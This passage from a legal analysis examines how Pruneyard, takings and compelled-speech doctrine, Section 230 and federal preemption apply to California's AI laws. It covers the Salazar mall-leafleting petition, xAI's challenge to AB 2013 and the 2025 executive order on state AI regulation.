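The number of state AI bills is a poor guide to the burden, because states enact only a fraction of what their legislators propose. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending in the states in 2025. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 state lawmakers had turned to narrower measures after governors vetoed or derailed broader ones. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was a leading example for both Thierer and a16z. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, asked Congress to override it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado has since repealed it.

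The lack of evidence matters more in court than in Congress. A company that relies on the *Pike* test has to show that a particular law imposes a substantial burden that clearly outweighs its benefits. Congress can preempt the same law simply because it prefers one national rule.

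## The argument that Pruneyard is a weak precedent

While Frazier and Thierer object to what state AI laws do to the national market, property-rights lawyers think the Supreme Court got *Pruneyard* wrong in 1980 and has since adopted rules that contradict it. In 2026 the owners of two California shopping centers asked the justices to overrule the decision.

### The leaflets in Redlands

Alex Salazar believes that men have no duty to support children born outside marriage, and he calls his cause "men's eMANcipation." In one leaflet, he declares that "Men are not owned by women through their bodies!" and tells readers to email him about meetings in Riverside. He had handed out leaflets seven times, but nobody had contacted him, so he had never given the hour-long talk he had prepared.

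Salazar asked to leaflet at Citrus Plaza and Mountain Grove, adjoining shopping centers in Redlands, California. Both centers ban petitions, political causes and pamphlets, and signs at the entrances warn that the Redlands police enforce the rules. The managers refused his request, and he sued under the state constitution.

The trial judge agreed that a blanket ban was unconstitutional but refused to order the centers to lift it while the case went on. Salazar had testified that he wanted to stand a few feet from the entrances of a Target, a cinema and a gym, and the California Supreme Court's *Ralphs* decision excludes store entrances from *Pruneyard*'s protection. The judge also thought the leaflets gave unlicensed legal advice, and that the advice was bad because failing to support a child can be a crime.

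In *Salazar v. Majestic Realty Co.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal reversed. Justice Helen Bendix wrote that Salazar was challenging the whole ban and had only told the centers' lawyers which spots he preferred. The leaflets stated his view of the law and invited people to a meeting, which is not legal advice. The centers said they had nothing like the PruneYard's courtyard, but their manager had described a lawn by the food court where customers ate and bands sometimes played. Bendix told the trial court to block the ban. She also told it to block a rule requiring written permission, because the centers had no criteria for granting it. The centers could still set reasonable rules on the time, place and manner of leafleting.

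The owners also argued that the internet had replaced the shopping center as the public square. Bendix doubted this, since people ignore most of what they see online, but said that only the state's Supreme Court could reconsider its 1979 ruling. She said her court also had to reject the owners' federal claims, because the US Supreme Court had already rejected them in *Pruneyard*. In February 2026 the California Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the owners asked the US Supreme Court to review it.

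### Physical access as a taking

The owners' takings argument depends on Supreme Court decisions since 1980. Sheridan, Basilio and colleagues point out in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that in 1980 the Court judged physical intrusions by the *Penn Central* balancing test, under which the PruneYard's owner lost for lack of evidence of harm.

Two years later, the Court adopted a stricter rule in *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982). A New York law required landlords to let cable companies attach wires and boxes to their buildings, usually for a single payment of $1. The equipment took up little space, but the Court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, even if it costs the owner little and the law is useful. Lawyers call this a per se rule because judges don't weigh any other factors.

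*Loretto* did not overrule *Pruneyard*. Justice Marshall, writing for the Court, distinguished it on the grounds that the students' visit was temporary and that the PruneYard's owner had not tried to keep the public out. The Court narrowed the first distinction in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), where it treated a public right to walk across a family's beachfront lot as a permanent occupation, although no walker would stay there.

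*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) went further. A California regulation let union organizers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Six justices held that this was a per se taking, even though the access was intermittent. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the state had taken the growers' right to exclude and given outsiders a right to enter.

If that is true of a strawberry grower's land, it seems at least as true of a mall that must admit activists all year. The dissenters cited *Pruneyard* to argue that courts should judge limited access by the balancing test. Roberts answered that the PruneYard was "open to the public, welcoming some 25,000 patrons a day." He said rules about how such a business treats people on its premises were "readily distinguishable" from a right to enter closed property.

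Sheridan and colleagues think this distinction makes little sense. A store invites people in to shop, and property law has long treated that invitation as a license with a limited purpose. They quote a question from a Washington Supreme Court opinion about how a court could tell a mall from a stadium or a theater. In *Loretto*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that a landlord gave up his claim to compensation for the cable boxes by letting in tenants. The owners' *Reply in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) adds that public access mattered in 1980 only as one factor in the balancing test, which no longer governs physical intrusions.

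That last argument is hard to reconcile with *Cedar Point*, where Roberts explained that the balancing test did not apply to the farms because they were not open to the public. But he distinguished *Pruneyard* without defending its reasoning. The owners also note that nobody in the later cases had asked the Court to overrule it.

Salazar's lawyer, Sperlein, argues in the *Brief in Opposition* that the owners' theory would also turn civil rights laws into takings, since they make hotels and restaurants admit people they would prefer to turn away. In 1964 the Supreme Court rejected a motel owner's claim that such a law was a taking. The owners reply that *Cedar Point* exempts long-established "background principles" of property law, which include rules on serving the public. Innkeepers have had to accept travelers for centuries, so the reply has some force, but it leaves unclear how old a rule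 must be to qualify.

### Hosting other people's speech

The owners rely mainly on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) for their speech argument. Mark Janus, an Illinois state employee, refused to pay about $45 a month to a union he had not joined. The Court held 5–4 that a state cannot make its workers subsidize a union's speech, and overruled a 1977 decision that had allowed such fees.

Sheridan and colleagues describe space in a shopping center as a subsidy in the form of land. Under the test they take from *Janus*, a state must show a compelling interest that it could not achieve by significantly less restrictive means. The Court did not require California to show this in *Pruneyard* (1980). They also revive Justice Powell's objection that posting a disclaimer is itself speech.

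The comparison with union fees is strained. Janus's money would have helped pay for the union's work, but Salazar prints his own leaflets and needs only a place to stand. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is a more direct precedent on hosting speakers. In that case, the Court unanimously upheld a law that pressed universities to give military recruiters equal access to law students. Roberts wrote that a law school does not speak by hosting recruiters, and cited *Pruneyard* in support.

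*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws about which posts social media platforms must carry. Texas relied on *Pruneyard*, arguing that a user's post was no more Facebook's speech than a student's petition had been the mall owner's. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, but she explained why *Pruneyard* could not justify controlling a curated feed such as Facebook's News Feed.

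The Court reasoned that the mall in *Pruneyard* was not expressing anything when it admitted or excluded people. A platform that selects and ranks posts by its own standards is making a product, much as a newspaper editor does, so a state that changes the selection changes what the platform expresses. Texas had stressed that nobody would mistake a user's opinions for the platform's, but Kagan replied that the Court had "never hinged" a compiler's protection on the risk of such a mistake.

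*Moody* therefore preserves *Pruneyard* but limits its reach. As Sperlein points out, an objection to hosting other people's speech succeeds only if the host is "engaged in its own expressive activity," which weakens the Redlands owners' position. But a state that wanted chatbots to give equal time to both political parties could not rely on *Pruneyard* if a chatbot's answers count as its developer's expression.

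*Moody v. NetChoice* did not settle whether the First Amendment protects content choices made by algorithms or AI. Justice Kagan's majority opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. Justice Barrett suggested in a concurrence that if a platform let an AI tool decide which posts were hateful and remove them, the decision might not reflect any person's expressive choice. Justice Alito, joined by Thomas and Gorsuch, wrote that everything in Kagan's opinion except the order sending the cases back was "nonbinding dicta."

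### The Supreme Court declines to hear the case

Sperlein mainly advised the justices not to take the case. It had not gone to trial, so there was little evidence about the burden on the centers, and nothing in the record showed that a customer had complained about people speaking there. He also denied that the lower courts disagreed about federal law. Some states protect speakers in malls and others do not, but he considered that difference "federalism." California relies heavily on signature gathering to put measures on the ballot, and mall owners have operated under the 1980 ruling for decades.

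The owners answered that more evidence would not matter, because the rule they wanted did not depend on economic harm. As an example of the possible harm, they cited a California restaurant whose revenue fell 40 percent after demonstrators gathered in its parking lot. The docket for the Supreme Court's *Majestic Realty Co., et al., Petitioners v. Alex Salazar* (2026) lists briefs supporting the owners from the Goldwater Institute, the Washington Legal Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Manhattan Institute, all of which favor strong property rights. No outside group had filed a brief for Salazar by mid-July. In a summary of its *Amicus Brief*, the Manhattan Institute calls the 1980 *Pruneyard* decision "very aberrant in First Amendment law."

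On October 5, 2026, the Court declined to take the case. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Majestic Realty v. Salazar* (2026) calls this a setback and describes *Pruneyard* as "the go-to citation" for governments that want to compel commercial speech.

The Court denies nearly all petitions, usually without giving a reason. Legal Tech Monitor's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in 25-906 Over Alito Dissent* (2026), discussing another petition, explains that a denial leaves the ruling below in place but does not endorse its reasoning or set a precedent. Salazar's victory in the Court of Appeal therefore stands, and lower courts must still follow *Pruneyard*. But the denial does not show that most of the justices agree with the 1980 decision. They may have wanted a case with a fuller record. The trial court had paused the lawsuit while the owners sought review, and the owners can raise the same federal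 claims again after a final judgment.

### A company's own rights

If the Court did overrule *Pruneyard*, the three California AI laws would be little affected, because none of them makes a company open its premises to anyone. The more important part of *Pruneyard* for AI is its condition that a state may add protections only as far as the regulated company's federal rights allow. Much of what these laws require is disclosure, so the right at issue is usually the First Amendment right not to speak.

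Lawfare, a legal and national security website, describes three standards for laws that compel speech. The choice among them often decides the case.

| Standard | Speech it usually covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
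| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own product or service | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, without an undue burden |

The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that an advertiser had only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts about his own services, and that the state could require him to disclose them to prevent deception.

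Courts disagree about how far *Zauderer* applies beyond misleading advertisements. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied it to a Berkeley rule requiring stores to tell customers about cell phone radiation. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, post notices about state-funded abortions. The notices described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and abortion was a controversial subject.

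California lost an important disclosure case in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A 2022 law, AB 587, required large social media platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to say whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they handled posts in those categories. A district judge had applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law.

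The Ninth Circuit reversed. It reasoned that the reports did more than describe a product, because a company has to take a position on bitterly disputed subjects to explain what it counts as hate speech or disinformation. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting rules probably failed it. California could have informed users with a narrower law, for example by asking whether a platform moderated certain categories but not how it defined them. In 2025 the state settled and agreed not to enforce those rules.

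### xAI's suit over training data

xAI, which IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) identifies as the owner of X, sued California at the end of 2025 to stop it from enforcing AB 2013, the training-data law. In a motion filed in January, it told the court that the law would "eviscerate" its trade secrets and "gut the AI industry," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It argued that the law was too vague, compelled it to speak, and took its property without compensation.

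AB 2013 requires a developer's summary to cover twelve subjects, including who owns the datasets, when the developer collected them, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material.

#### Compelled speech

On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the suit continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because, although they do not advertise anything, they help people choose between competing AI products. For instance, someone using a model for medical questions might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data.

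xAI contended that California was trying to influence the opinions its models express by exposing the data behind them. It pointed to a complaint about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases." Bernal noted that the phrase came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law itself regulates what a model may say. That separates AB 2013 from the Texas and Florida laws in *Moody*, which would have changed what platforms showed their users.

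Bernal then declined to use *Zauderer*, although by his account xAI had proposed it. He chose *Central Hudson* because he thought the Supreme Court had seldom applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. California still won at this stage, because he found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually prevail, since evidence might show that the summaries help consumers very little or that the law requires more than necessary. Lawfare notes that courts have traditionally reviewed disclosure laws less closely than this.

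Bernal may have been stricter than Ninth Circuit precedent required. The Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to the Berkeley rule, which was not about misleading advertisements either. Most of AB 2013's subjects, such as a dataset's size or the dates when a developer collected it, are plainer facts than a definition of hate speech. xAI's best target is probably the question about copyrighted material. Copyright owners are suing AI companies over training data, and a developer could argue that the answer is neither simple nor uncontroversial.

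#### Trade secrets

The takings claim failed because Bernal found xAI's account of its losses too abstract. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the company had to show the law would make it reveal trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others do not know it.

The law on whether disclosing trade secrets is a taking comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), not from the shopping center cases. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the government data about its pesticides. The Court found that publishing the data could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality, but not if Monsanto had submitted them knowing that officials might publish them.

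California can argue that developers have known about AB 2013 since Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024. This argument is weaker for older models, because the law also covers systems released from 2022 onward. xAI could reply that Monsanto received a license to sell pesticides in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop, the Court refused to treat ordinary commerce as a similar government benefit.

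*Cedar Point* might help xAI a little. A trade secret is valuable because other people don't have it, so a company could argue that forced publication destroys its right to exclude just as forcing a farm to admit strangers does. But *Ruckelshaus* used a balancing test, and *Cedar Point* dealt with physical entry. Even under a per se rule, xAI would first have to identify a secret that the law makes it publish.

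That may be difficult, because the law requires only a high-level summary. Popular AI notes that xAI has already posted one that lists broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material. If California accepts that summary, the company has lost little. If the state demands much more detail, the claim becomes stronger. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

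California avoided much of this problem in SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The Institute for Law & AI's commentary calls this a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims, though it may also leave the public with less information.

#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where it wants strict scrutiny, as in *X Corp.* California defends the summaries as factual descriptions of a product, subject to a more lenient test, and says that xAI has not named a single trade secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief by the free speech group, says that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems. Free speech advocates therefore do not all side with the company.

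At the November argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Bernal has paused the case while the appeal is pending, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so even if California wins, the company could still try to prove its claims with better evidence.

A ruling that favors strict scrutiny would worry defenders of other state laws, especially SB 53. That law requires large developers to publish their own judgments about catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that these judgments resemble the definitions of hate speech in *X Corp.* California would answer that a developer's account of how it tests its model is more like a safety label than a political opinion. SB 243 is less exposed because it requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are machines,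 which a court would find hard to treat as anything but a fact about the product.

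## Whether a state constitutional right withstands a federal statute

A state constitutional right usually has no more protection from Congress than an ordinary state statute does. This limits its value against federal preemption of AI rules. An AI company that fails to defeat a California law in court can still ask Congress to preempt it, and defenders of state protections might then look to the state constitution for rights that Congress cannot easily override.

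### What the Supremacy Clause covers

Article VI of the federal Constitution makes that Constitution and valid federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land." State judges must follow them, "any Thing in the Constitution or Laws of any State to the Contrary notwithstanding." The clause ranks both state constitutions and state laws below a valid act of Congress.

A federal statute can preempt state law only if it is valid. If Congress exceeds its powers or violates the Bill of Rights, the statute cannot displace state law of any kind. A state constitution cannot limit Congress, so only the federal Constitution can invalidate the statute. Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, and chatbots are easily offered across state lines.

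Congress has even written a statute to override a limit in a state constitution. Arkansas's constitution capped the interest that lenders could charge, which put local banks at a disadvantage against banks from states that allowed higher rates. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which also permits stricter state rules on financial privacy, let local banks match their competitors' rates in any state whose constitution had a cap like Arkansas's. A federal appeals court upheld the provision in 2001.

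### PragerU's suit against YouTube

The closest parallel to the PruneYard students' claim is a suit against YouTube by PragerU, which makes mostly conservative videos. YouTube kept advertisements off some of PragerU's videos and hid some from people using Restricted Mode, an optional filter for schools, libraries and families. PragerU believed YouTube objected to its politics. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed PragerU's First Amendment claim because YouTube is not part of the government, and left the claims under California law to the state courts.

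PragerU refiled those claims in Santa Clara County, where the PruneYard is. It called YouTube "the cyber equivalent of a town square" and argued that the state constitution's speech clause applied on the site as it does in a mall. YouTube relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The law also bars liability "under any State or local law that is inconsistent with this section."

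Judge Brian Walsh rejected the speech claim for two reasons, according to the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Law and Motion Tentative Rulings* (2019). First, PragerU could still post on YouTube and was complaining only about Restricted Mode and the advertising program. Walsh thought neither resembled a town square, because YouTube had designed both to be selective. He did not decide whether YouTube as a whole might qualify, but said that treating it that way would be "a dramatic expansion" of the 1979 ruling. Second, he held that Section 230 barred the claim regardless, and quoted the Supremacy Clause.

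The California Court of Appeal's *Prager Univ. v. Google LLC* (2022) affirmed on narrower grounds.

| PragerU's claim | Trial court | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| State constitution's speech clause | No public forum, and Section 230 bars the claim anyway | Section 230 bars it |
| Unruh Act, California's civil rights law for businesses | Section 230 bars it | Section 230 bars it |
| Unfair competition | Section 230 bars most of it; any fraud claim fails because YouTube's statements were too vague or PragerU lacked standing | Section 230 bars most of it; PragerU lacked standing to claim fraud |
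| Duty of good faith implied in its contracts | The contracts allowed what YouTube did | YouTube had made no contractual promise to limit its discretion |

The appeals court held that PragerU was trying to make YouTube liable for choosing what to publish, and that Section 230 bars such a claim "however denominated." It therefore never decided whether California's speech right extends to YouTube. Section 230 does not mention state constitutions, but the court readily treated California's as "State or local law."

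A contract might have helped PragerU more. *Prager's Lawsuit Over Biased Content Moderation Decisively Fails Again* (Goldman 2022) quotes the court's view that Section 230 does not necessarily bar a suit against a service that has agreed to limit its editorial choices. YouTube had made no such agreement. PragerU argued that YouTube had given up its federal immunity by choosing California law in its terms of service, but the court answered that the clause only settles which state's law governs the contract.

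PragerU also argued that Section 230 violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments by taking away its claims under state law. This kind of argument could in principle succeed, because the federal Constitution, unlike California's, can override a federal statute. The court rejected it because a private company, not the government, had restricted the videos. The court reasoned that if a judge's refusal to hear a claim against a private company counted as state action, the Constitution would govern every private dispute.

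The California Court of Appeal's *Rutenburg v. Twitter* (2023) is a clearer test, because the claim rested on the state constitution alone. Maria Rutenburg, who wanted to reply to Donald Trump's tweets, sued after Twitter deleted some of them, put warning labels on others and then suspended his account. The court ruled that Section 230 barred her claim and that calling the claim constitutional "makes no difference." The opinion is unpublished, like the appeals court's ruling against Clearview, whereas *Prager* is published and binds the state's trial courts.

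These decisions may matter less for chatbots, because Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provides. PragerU argued that YouTube's filtering algorithm made YouTube an information provider. The court disagreed, partly because YouTube had not supplied the algorithm to anyone over the internet. A chatbot company does supply its users with text that its model generated. Section 230 might therefore not bar a suit over that text, whether the suit relied on a state constitutional right or on ordinary negligence.

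### Employees' privacy and federal labor law

Courts have also had to decide whether section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act preempts claims under the privacy right that California voters added in 1972. Section 301 lets employers and unions sue each other in federal court for breaking a labor contract. The US Supreme Court decided that federal law must govern the meaning of these contracts, so that the same words mean the same thing in every state. In 1985 it held that section 301 also preempts other state claims that depend substantially on interpreting a labor contract.

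A few years later, Southern California Edison introduced random drug tests without its union's agreement, and the union sued under the California Constitution. Judge Goodwin's opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *Utility Workers v. Southern California Edison* (1988) held that section 301 preempted the claim. The court thought the claim depended on the labor contract. It also suggested that preemption followed simply because an employer and a union could negotiate over drug testing.

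The Ninth Circuit relied on that reasoning in *Stikes v. Chevron* (1990) when it rejected another employee's privacy claim. It said that even if workers could not waive their right to privacy, the right was not absolute, and a court might need to read the labor contract to decide how far the right extended. On this approach, workers who joined a union could lose a constitutional right that nonunion workers kept.

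In *Cramer v. Consolidated Freightways Inc* (2001), the Ninth Circuit corrected the rule. Consolidated Freightways had put cameras and listening devices behind two-way mirrors at a truck terminal in Mira Loma, California, supposedly to catch drivers using drugs. A mirror in a men's restroom fell and exposed one of the cameras. California makes it a crime to install a two-way mirror that lets someone see into a restroom.

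The drivers sued for invasion of privacy. Consolidated replied that a judge would have to interpret its labor contract to know how much privacy the drivers could expect, because the contract covered drug tests and the use of videotapes to discipline employees. Judge Raymond Fisher, writing for the majority of an 11-judge panel, called this a "creative linkage" that did not justify preemption. He rejected the suggestion in *Utility Workers* that preemption covers any subject a union could negotiate. Section 301 preempts a state claim only if the court must interpret an existing contract provision that is reasonably relevant to the dispute.

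Consolidated also argued that a labor contract covering workers in several states should override inconsistent state laws. Fisher answered that Congress had not given employers and unions the power to displace whatever state regulation they found inconvenient. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain, dissenting, accepted the majority's general rule but thought the contract's provisions on video could reasonably affect how much privacy the drivers expected.

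*Cramer* left the older drug-testing results in doubt without overruling them. Fisher wrote that they might have been correct even under the new rule, but that he did not need to decide. He noted that labor contracts often set out how drug tests work, so an employee who challenges such a test may still have to argue about what the contract means. The Ninth Circuit may therefore still hold some constitutional privacy claims preempted, but no longer just because the union could have bargained over the subject.

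The criminal law on two-way mirrors also helped the drivers. Fisher reasoned that even if the contract had allowed the mirrors, that part of it would have been void. A claim under the state constitution alone is more exposed to preemption, because the test in *Hill* depends on what people reasonably expect and whether they have consented, and a labor contract may bear on both. Here an ordinary statute with a flat prohibition protected the workers' claims from federal preemption more firmly than the state constitution did.

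State statutes still benefit from the narrower rule. In *Alaska Airlines v. Schurke* (Berzon, 2018), the Ninth Circuit considered a claim under a Washington law that lets employees reschedule vacation leave for family medical reasons. It held that the similar federal labor law for airlines and railroads did not preempt the claim, even though the worker's vacation came from a labor contract.

### Missouri's judges

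*Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991) is the best authority for giving a state constitution extra weight. Missouri's constitution required most judges to retire at 70. Two judges sued under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which applies to state governments as employers but exempts some appointed officials who make policy. It was unclear whether the exemption covered judges.

Justice O'Connor, writing for the US Supreme Court, resolved the doubt in Missouri's favor. She thought choosing who may serve as a judge was central to a state's power to govern itself, so Congress could interfere with that choice only if it made its intention "unmistakably clear in the language of the statute." She also stressed that the people of Missouri had set the age limit themselves. A defender of California's privacy right could say that the state's voters made an equally deliberate choice in 1972.

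But O'Connor's rule applies only when a federal statute is unclear. She accepted that Congress may impose its will on the states when it acts within its constitutional powers, so a plainly worded statute could have overridden Missouri's constitution. Justice White, who agreed that the judges should lose, thought even this rule went too far.

The rule also depends more on the subject of the state law than on whether it is in the state's constitution or a statute. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Court applied *Gregory* to a Missouri statute that stopped cities from offering telephone service. A federal law barred states from preventing "any entity" from entering the telecommunications market. The Court found those words not clear enough to limit a state's control over its own cities.

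*Gregory* gives little direct help to a state that makes a private developer publish safety information, because the state is not deciding how to govern itself. It would be more useful if a federal AI law seemed to stop a state from controlling how its own judges or police use AI. Alvarez warned that the 2025 ban on state AI laws might have had this effect on state courts. Under *Gregory*, Congress would probably have to say plainly that it meant to override such a state rule, whether the rule was in a statute, a court rule or a constitutional amendment.

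Defenders of state laws can draw a somewhat wider argument from *Bond v. United States* (2014). Bond spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the chemical weapons treaty. The Supreme Court cited *Gregory* and refused to assume that Congress had meant to make a local assault a federal crime. California could argue that courts should be equally reluctant to assume that Congress has taken over consumer safety.

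That would help most against a vague federal AI law. If Congress wrote an express preemption clause, its intent to displace some state law would be clear, and the dispute would be about which laws the clause covered. Under the *Franklin* decision on Puerto Rico's debts, courts answer that question from the clause's plain wording, without a presumption in the state's favor.

### Fashion Valley and borrowed state law

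Federal statutes do not always compete with state constitutions. In the Fashion Valley case, California's speech right became part of a federal labor charge.

In October 1998, about 30 members and supporters of a union handed out leaflets outside the Robinsons-May department store at the Fashion Valley mall in San Diego. The union represented pressroom workers at the *San Diego Union-Tribune*, and the store advertised in the paper. The mall made them leave because they had no permit, which required a promise not to urge shoppers to boycott any of the mall's stores. The union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the federal law protecting workers' right to organize and act together.

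Federal labor law normally lets a business keep outside organizers off its property, but Ginsburg (2006) wrote in *Fashion Valley Mall, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* that it may do so "if and only if it has that right under state law." His court, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., therefore needed to know whether California's constitution allowed the mall's boycott rule. No California court had decided the question, so the appeals court asked the state's highest court.

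The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against the mall, and in 2008 the federal court enforced the Board's order. By violating the state constitution, the mall had also committed an unfair labor practice under federal law. The mall then argued that California had taken its property without compensation, but the federal court said it had raised the argument too late.

The case shows that a state constitutional right can gain force from a federal statute, but not that it could resist one. *Brief for the National Labor Relations Board in Opposition* (Garre, Meisburg and colleagues) reports that the Board told the California court it had "no institutional interest" in the answer and wanted only to apply California's property law, whatever that law turned out to be. In an earlier dispute over a grocery store's parking lot, the federal court had already looked to California law and found that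 the store could exclude union handbillers.

Congress could borrow state law for AI in the same way. If a federal act let people sue over an AI system that violated their privacy "under state law," a Californian could probably rely on the 1972 amendment. A later Congress could remove those words and set a single national definition.

### What constitutional status adds

A state constitution mainly protects a right from the state's own politicians. Legislators might repeal SB 53 under pressure from industry, or because the federal government had made funding depend on its repeal. They could remove the privacy right only if two-thirds of each house proposed an amendment and the voters approved it.

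The attorney general also cannot bargain the right away, as the state did with the reporting rules that X Corp. challenged. The plaintiffs suing Clearview AI under the privacy clause brought their own claim, which a similar promise by the state would not end.

California's constitution also gives ordinary statutes some protection during a preemption dispute. Article III, section 3.5 bars state administrative agencies from refusing to enforce a statute because they believe federal law preempts it, unless an appellate court has ruled that it does. If Congress passed an AI law that arguably displaced California's rules on automated decisions, the privacy agency could not stop enforcing those rules just because it agreed with companies that they were preempted. A company could still ask a federal judge for an order against the agency, and the state constitution would be no defense.

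The other advantage of a constitutional right is its general wording. The privacy clause does not mention AI and applies equally to employers, banks and insurers. If Congress displaced only state laws that single out AI, the claim against Clearview could survive while SB 53, SB 243 and AB 2013 were preempted. But negligence and unfair competition law would survive for the same reason, so all generally applicable laws share this advantage.

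Congress can also take that advantage away with a broader clause, such as the one in the Airline Deregulation Act. In *Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* (2014), Northwest had expelled a rabbi from its frequent flyer program, saying that he complained too often. He sued under Minnesota's rule that parties to a contract must act in good faith. The rule was not specific to airlines, but the Supreme Court unanimously held his claim preempted. A federal AI law with equally broad wording could defeat a claim under California's privacy clause.

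## Whether the president or an agency can override state AI laws alone

In the cases about YouTube, labor contracts and airlines, the state right lost to a statute that Congress had passed. Congress has not passed a statute that preempts state AI laws, but the Trump administration has tried to restrain them since December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order. A federal agency can sometimes override one, but only with power that Congress gave it, and no agency seems to have done so for AI.

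### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he complained that 50 sets of rules make compliance hard for startups, that some states require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. He told federal officials to act against such laws, mostly within 90 days, but did not declare any state law void.

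| Who | What Trump ordered | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | A task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | Created January 9, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | A list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026 | Apparently not published |
| Commerce Department | A notice denying leftover broadband money to states on the list | Apparently not issued |
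| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | A proceeding on a national disclosure standard, starting within 90 days of the Commerce list | Apparently not started |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A policy statement by March 11, 2026, on state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | Proposed July 1, 2026, but not final |
| White House advisers | A proposal for a federal statute | Framework released March 20, 2026 |

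The attorney general set up the task force in a memo to all staff, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The broadband penalty applies to states on the Commerce list, and the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication. The list was due March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which reviewed the year's federal moves on November 29, did not mention a published list.

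In the March framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," a request that has no legal force. The privacy group EPIC responded the same day that the plan was "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." Trump had told his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own use of AI. He had written in the order that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, apparently conceding that he could not create one himself.

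### Federal preferences and federal law

Challengers to state laws lost two recent Supremacy Clause cases in which they relied on something less definite than the text of a federal law.

In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company challenged Virginia's ban on uranium mining, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act displaced the ban because the Act leaves nuclear safety to federal regulators. The Supreme Court ruled for Virginia, 6–3. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a company cannot defeat a state law by invoking "some brooding federal interest" and must identify the constitutional or statutory text that displaces it. Only Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh joined his opinion.

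A five-justice majority adopted much the same principle in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Kansas had convicted three immigrants without permission to work in the United States of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took restaurant jobs. They argued that federal immigration law left such cases to federal officials. Justice Alito answered that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers."

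Trump's order declares it "the policy of the United States" to stay ahead in AI through minimal regulation. Under *Garcia*, SB 53 can conflict with that policy and still be valid, because the policy is a preference of the executive branch. To invalidate SB 53, a company would have to show that it conflicts with an act of Congress or the Constitution.

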